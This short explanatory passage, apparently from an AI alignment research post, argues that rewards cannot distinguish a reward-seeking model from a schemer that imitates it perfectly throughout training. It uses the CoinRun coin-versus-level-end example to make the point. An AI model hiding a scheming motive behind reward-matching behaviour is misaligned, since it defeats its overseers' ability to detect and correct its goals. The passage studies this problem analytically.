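### What rewards can rule out

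Reward can favor one motive over another only if the two lead to different actions and those actions earn different rewards. In CoinRun, the agent earned more reward by avoiding lava, but it earned the same reward whether it pursued the coin or the right-hand end of the level, because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in a few training levels made pursuing the coin earn more. No such change would separate a reward-seeker from a schemer that imitated it perfectly throughout training, because both would earn the same reward every time. One might still be easier for a network to learn, but that would depend on the network and its earlier training.

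Much like Dennett, Mallen and Shlegeris use "motive" for a description that helps predict what a model will do, without assuming that it corresponds to any particular mechanism inside the model. On this view, saying that a model is a schemer and not a reward-seeker is a claim about what it would do in situations that training didn't cover. That claim can be true or false even if the model's rewards can't reveal its motive and no one tests it.
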